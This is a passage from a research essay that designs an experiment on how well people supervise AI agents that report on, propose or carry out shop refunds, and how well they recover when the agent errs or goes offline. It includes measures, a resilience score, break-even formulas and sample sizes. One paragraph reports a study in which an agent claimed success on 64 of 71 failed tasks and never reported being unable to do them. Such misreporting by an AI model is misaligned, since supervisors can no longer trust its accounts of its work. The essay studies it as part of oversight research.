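| Griffiths and colleagues (air traffic) | Yes | Yes | Failure only | Yes | No | Yes |

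Some of these entries are judgement calls. The two tools in Balepur and colleagues' study had different information, because only the agent had access to people's code. The study by He and colleagues used one agent throughout, but it wrote the plan in all four groups, and the fully automatic group had no chance to recover from the agent's errors.

Balepur and colleagues come closest to such a test. The main gap in their study is that the agent never made a planted mistake, and planted mistakes are the strongest part of the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. An experiment that combined the two designs would meet most of the requirements.

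### A possible experiment

Handling refund requests at an online shop would be a suitable task. People can learn it in an hour, every case has a correct answer, and mistakes cost money. Participants would first handle ten requests by hand. The researchers would then randomly assign those who got at least eight right to one of three groups.

| Group | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
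| Reporting | Finds and summarises the order, payment and delivery records | Decides on the refund and enters it |
| Proposing | Also recommends a refund | Accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation and enters the refund |
| Acting | Also enters the refund | Can inspect the refund and correct it |

An agent that proposes actions, rather than only reporting, takes over the choice of what to do, and one that acts also carries it out. To keep these steps separate, people in the proposing group have to enter refunds themselves, even though a real product would probably do it for them once they agreed.

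Every group would receive a new request every two minutes. Without a fixed pace, the acting group would finish the same cases much sooner and reach the failure less tired. People would answer customers' emails in any time left over. This side task matters because people rarely sit and watch an agent. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

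The agent would handle 60 requests correctly over two hours and then fail for the first time. In each group, half the people would see the agent take a wrong action, and the rest would lose its service. Nobody should face both failures, because people who had seen one would be watching for another.

**Wrong action.** A customer buys a kettle and a laptop and returns the kettle. The agent matches the return to the laptop. In the reporting group it states that the laptop came back, in the proposing group it also recommends refunding the laptop, and in the acting group it enters that refund. The warehouse record, one click away, shows that the kettle came back. The money leaves the shop's account ten minutes after the refund is entered, so every group has the same time to correct it.

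The error has to start in the analysis so that it reaches every group. If the agent misread the refund policy, the reporting group would never encounter the mistake, because their agent doesn't apply the policy. Avoiding such mistakes is an advantage of less automation, but it doesn't show how well people recover from mistakes.

The agent would give no sign of trouble, which is realistic. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, ran an agent on 361 tasks that involved operating a computer. It failed 71 of them, and claimed success at the end of 64 of those. The agent had a way to report that it couldn't do a task, but never did so in about 9,100 calls to the model.

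**Loss of service.** The agent stops in the middle of a request, and the person sees a message that it is unavailable. Everyone then handles the next 20 requests using the original records. People in the acting group haven't entered a refund for two hours and must also work out whether the agent had already paid the refund it was working on.

### What to measure

Routine performance is the share of the first 60 refunds that are correct, the time a person spends on each, and the number of emails they answer. After a wrong action, the main measure is whether the wrong refund goes out. After a loss of service, it is how many of the next 20 refunds people complete correctly and on time.

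The first failure should count most because, as *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* points out, drivers who repeatedly meet the same few kinds of failure may become well practised at responding to them. In the wrong-action version, the agent could repeat its mix-up in half of the next 20 requests, but responses to those repeats should be a separate measure of how people adapt.

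To measure awareness, the researchers could hide the screens shortly before the failure and ask questions. Wang and colleagues describe poor visibility as not being able to tell what an agent is doing, has done or plans to do next. The researchers could therefore ask which request the agent is working on, what the last customer returned and which refunds will leave the account in the next ten minutes. People in the reporting and proposing groups would answer questions about the same requests, although they had entered the refunds themselves.

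Stopping people to ask questions may make them more alert. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure awareness, partly because doing so would have interrupted the task. A study could question a random half of each group and check whether they handle the failure differently from the other half.

Logs should record which original records people open and for how long, because simple counts of activity would be less useful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who fixed a silent defect didn't type faster or move the cursor more than people who missed one, and eye movements didn't reliably distinguish the two groups. Those who fixed a defect did spend more of the task not typing (62%, compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading.

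The proposing group is particularly difficult to test because participants may approve recommendations without considering them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Perplexity and Anthropic regard approval fatigue as a central weakness of asking people to confirm actions. Participants who accept every recommendation within two seconds aren't really making the decisions. The researchers shouldn't exclude them, because real supervisors do the same, but they should report how often it happens.

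The experiment would also leave out some of what supervisors do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice (2026)* describes four kinds of oversight by software developers: limiting the agent beforehand, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. Participants in the experiment could only watch and review. Letting them write instructions would be more realistic, but some would then prevent the failure, and the groups would no longer face the same failure.

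### A score for loss and recovery

A count of missed errors doesn't show how long people take to recover. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a score that combines the depth of a loss with its duration. (This is a separate project from the chatbot experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues.) Researchers divide the period after the failure into equal windows and compare performance in each with performance before the failure:

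score = 1 − average of (1 − performance in the window / performance before).

Windows in which people do better than before count as no loss. A score of 1 means people lost nothing, and a score of 0 means they achieved nothing after the failure.

Liu applied this to an earlier chess experiment in which people chose a move, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. In one group, the advice was right 80% of the time for 20 positions, then 20% for the last ten. The share of good final moves was .696 in the ten positions before the change, .208 in the first five after it and .328 in the last five. People kept 30% of their earlier performance at first and 47% later. The score is the average of the two, .385 (95% interval .322 to .455).

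People's first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop, so the positions hadn't simply become harder. The .208 figure is also very close to the AI's new accuracy, as it would be if nearly everyone had followed the advice. People began to adapt within ten positions, but only about 8% of those Liu could score individually got back to 90% of their earlier level.

The score would be useful in the refund experiment, with four windows of five requests, but it shouldn't be the main result. It measures loss relative to performance with the AI, so the same performance after a failure scores lower if the AI had been helping more. Suppose the acting group gets 95% of refunds right before the failure and the reporting group 80%, and both get 57% right afterwards. The acting group scores .60 and the reporting group .71. A researcher who compared only these scores would find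 a lumberjack effect almost every time automation helped.

Liu recommends reporting performance under normal conditions next to the score, because people who ignore the AI altogether can look resilient. In a study of judgements about art, those who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (rank correlation −.42). For agents, researchers should report the plain results before and after the failure, and use the score only to describe recovery. They also need to say which period they used as the baseline, because the score rose from .385 to .443 when Liu used all 20 earlier chess positions instead of the last ten.

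### How large an effect would matter?

A real effect can still be too small to change anyone's choice of agent. Griffiths and colleagues found that people with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, a moderate difference (d = 0.46 standard deviations). The number of conflicts people resolved did not differ significantly. A 12-second delay can matter a great deal when two aircraft are in conflict, but hardly at all when a supervisor has ten minutes left to deal with a refund.

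*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) compares the expected value of having a person or a machine detect failures, based on the chance of a failure, how often each misses one or raises a false alarm, and what right and wrong decisions are worth. The same reasoning can be used to compare two versions of an agent.

Suppose letting the agent act saves *s* minutes on each run that goes well. A missed failure costs *L* minutes of work, and people miss a larger share of failures when the agent acts, by Δ*m*. If the agent fails on a share *p* of its runs, acting gains (1 − *p*) × *s* and loses *p* × *L* × Δ*m* per run. The two are equal when

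*p*\* = *s* / (*s* + *L*Δ*m*).

Acting is better below this failure rate and worse above it. Suppose that acting on a software task saves 12 minutes but raises the share of failures people miss by 10 percentage points, and that each missed failure loses 6,000 minutes (100 hours). Then *p*\* = 12 / (12 + 600), or about 2%. None of these figures comes from a study, and the answer depends heavily on them. If a missed failure loses 10 hours instead, *p*\* rises to about 17%.

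Kumar and colleagues' agent failed about 20% of its tasks, well above either figure. But *p* should count only failures that cause a loss of *L*, and few failed benchmark tasks would lose anyone 100 hours.

The saving isn't guaranteed either. *When Should Users Check? (2025)* tested 48 people on long tasks with an agent and found that confirming the agent's work at intermediate points cut their time by 13.5%. The same team had found earlier that people disliked checking only at the end. When agents make mistakes, early checks can save people from redoing work. Since *s* covers only runs that go well, researchers should measure it on those runs separately.

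The formula also assumes that every missed failure does the same harm and every caught failure does none. Neither is true of an agent that acts, because it may do damage before anyone can respond. Researchers can allow for this by replacing *L*Δ*m* with the difference between the groups in average loss per failure, including the failures people caught. In the refund experiment, they could add up the money lost. They would still have to decide how to count rare disasters, since one deleted database could outweigh thousands of small errors.

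### How many people?

The break-even formula also gives the smallest effect the experiment should be able to detect. With the same illustrative costs, letting an agent that fails on 1% of its runs act is worthwhile unless doing so raises the share of its failures that people miss by more than about 20 percentage points. If the agent fails on 2% of its runs, the limit is about 10 points.

For two equal groups in which shares *a* and *b* miss the failure, with *c* the average of the two, the number of people needed in each group is

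*n* = [1.96√(2*c*(1 − *c*)) + 0.84√(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² / (*a* − *b*)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The table assumes that half the people in the less automated group miss the failure. That is plausible for a silent error, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment failed to fix 61% of such errors.

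| Agent fails on | Extra misses that cancel the saving | Comparison | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of runs | 40 points | 50% and 90% | 20 |
| 1% of runs | 20 points | 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 2% of runs | 10 points | 50% and 60% | 387 |
| 5% of runs | 4 points | 50% and 54% | More than 2,000 |

A more reliable agent is therefore easier to study in one respect, because only a large rise in misses would make it a bad choice. When an agent fails often, even a small rise matters, and an experiment of ordinary size could easily leave it undetected.

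The full refund experiment has three groups and two kinds of failure. It would need 558 people to detect a 20-point difference and about 2,320 to detect a 10-point one. These numbers are minimums. Researchers who plan to compare reporting with proposing and proposing with acting should use a stricter significance threshold, because running two tests makes a false positive more likely. For a 20-point difference, halving the threshold to 2.5% raises the number of people needed for each combination of group and failure from 93 to 113. Some participants will also drop out or fail attention checks. He and colleagues recruited 347 people to end up with 248.

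He and colleagues used a standard program to calculate how many people they needed to detect a moderate effect across four groups, and planned for 244, or about 61 per group. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 25 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome, so their experiment could have missed smaller differences that would still matter to a company choosing an agent.

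On a small budget, the best first test is the wrong-action version with only the reporting and acting groups. It needs 186 people to detect a 20-point difference, and it tests the least understood kind of failure. It can't show whether the choice or the execution causes a difference, but that matters only if there is one.

### What the results would show

The lumberjack effect would carry over to agents if the acting group did better than the reporting group while the agent worked and worse when it failed. If the proposing group did about as badly as the acting group when the agent failed, the loss in performance would come from handing over the choice, as the 2014 meta-analysis suggested. If it did about as well as the reporting group, the loss would come from handing over the execution, as it did in the Berlin experiment.

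The proposed explanation would gain support if the acting group also knew less before the failure and if the people who knew least recovered worst. The second finding would be weaker evidence, because experimenters can't assign awareness at random.

Some results would limit the effect without refuting it. The acting group might miss more wrong refunds but cope just as well after a visible breakdown. Supervisors would then need better ways to check an agent's work, and practice at doing it by hand would help them less. Or the loss might appear only among people who were busy with emails when the agent failed. Repeating the experiment without the emails would test that properly.

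To refute the effect, the acting group would have to do clearly better while the agent worked, and the results would have to rule out any rise in misses large enough to matter. A statistically nonsignificant difference in misses wouldn't be enough. Suppose half of each group misses the wrong refund. With 93 people per group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14 points fewer misses to 14 points more, so a substantial loss would still be possible. With 387 per group, the interval would narrow to about 7 points either way, which would rule out a 10-point rise. At a failure rate of 2% or less, letting the agent act would then be worthwhile under the illustrative costs.

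The acting group might also recover *better*, as people with the most automated aid did in one of the experiments by Lorenz and colleagues. That would contradict the general prediction, and researchers could check the logs to see whether this group, too, had used its spare time to study the cases.

If the acting group gained nothing while the agent worked, the experiment would not have tested the trade-off, though it might still show that the acting version was a bad product.

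None of these results would settle what happens to supervisors after months with an agent. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with other kinds of work, such as programming, before generalising from refund clerks.

### What field data could add

Companies that use agents could supply data that an experiment can't on how often agents fail in real work and what happens to supervisors over months. They would have to count all runs, including the successful ones. They would also need someone to independently check a random sample for errors that nobody noticed, because counting only reported failures would make inattentive supervisors look better than they are.

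Ordinary comparisons between users would be misleading, because people who let an agent act alone may be more skilled or may give it easier tasks. A company could avoid this by randomly choosing which teams start with an agent that acts alone and which start with one that only proposes actions, then comparing how much work they finish and how many errors reach customers. It could also use unplanned outages to test how well teams work without the agent. If teams that had used the acting agent for six months had more trouble than teams that had used it for a week, and the teams with the proposing agent showed no such difference, loss of skill would be a likely reason.

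Researchers could also test for the lumberjack effect when a company changes a product's default settings, as Anthropic did when it made automatic review the default in Claude Code. But companies often change the model or the interface at about the same time, so simply comparing results from before and after wouldn't isolate the effect of the setting.

Surveys can collect information that logs leave out. Mittal and colleagues asked people what they did to recover immediately after a failure, what they changed in the longer term, and how likely they were to delegate similar work again. Asking these questions within a day of each failure would reduce memory errors. The answers would also show whether people recover by doing the work themselves or by asking the agent to try again, which determines how much their manual skill matters.

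Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring how well people oversee agents during normal use, but they warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge individual workers. A company could also occasionally plant a harmless error to see whether anyone catches it. Judging individuals would distort the results, because people who expect a planted error to affect their pay will check more carefully than usual. Reporting results only for whole teams, and keeping individual records from managers, would reduce both problems.
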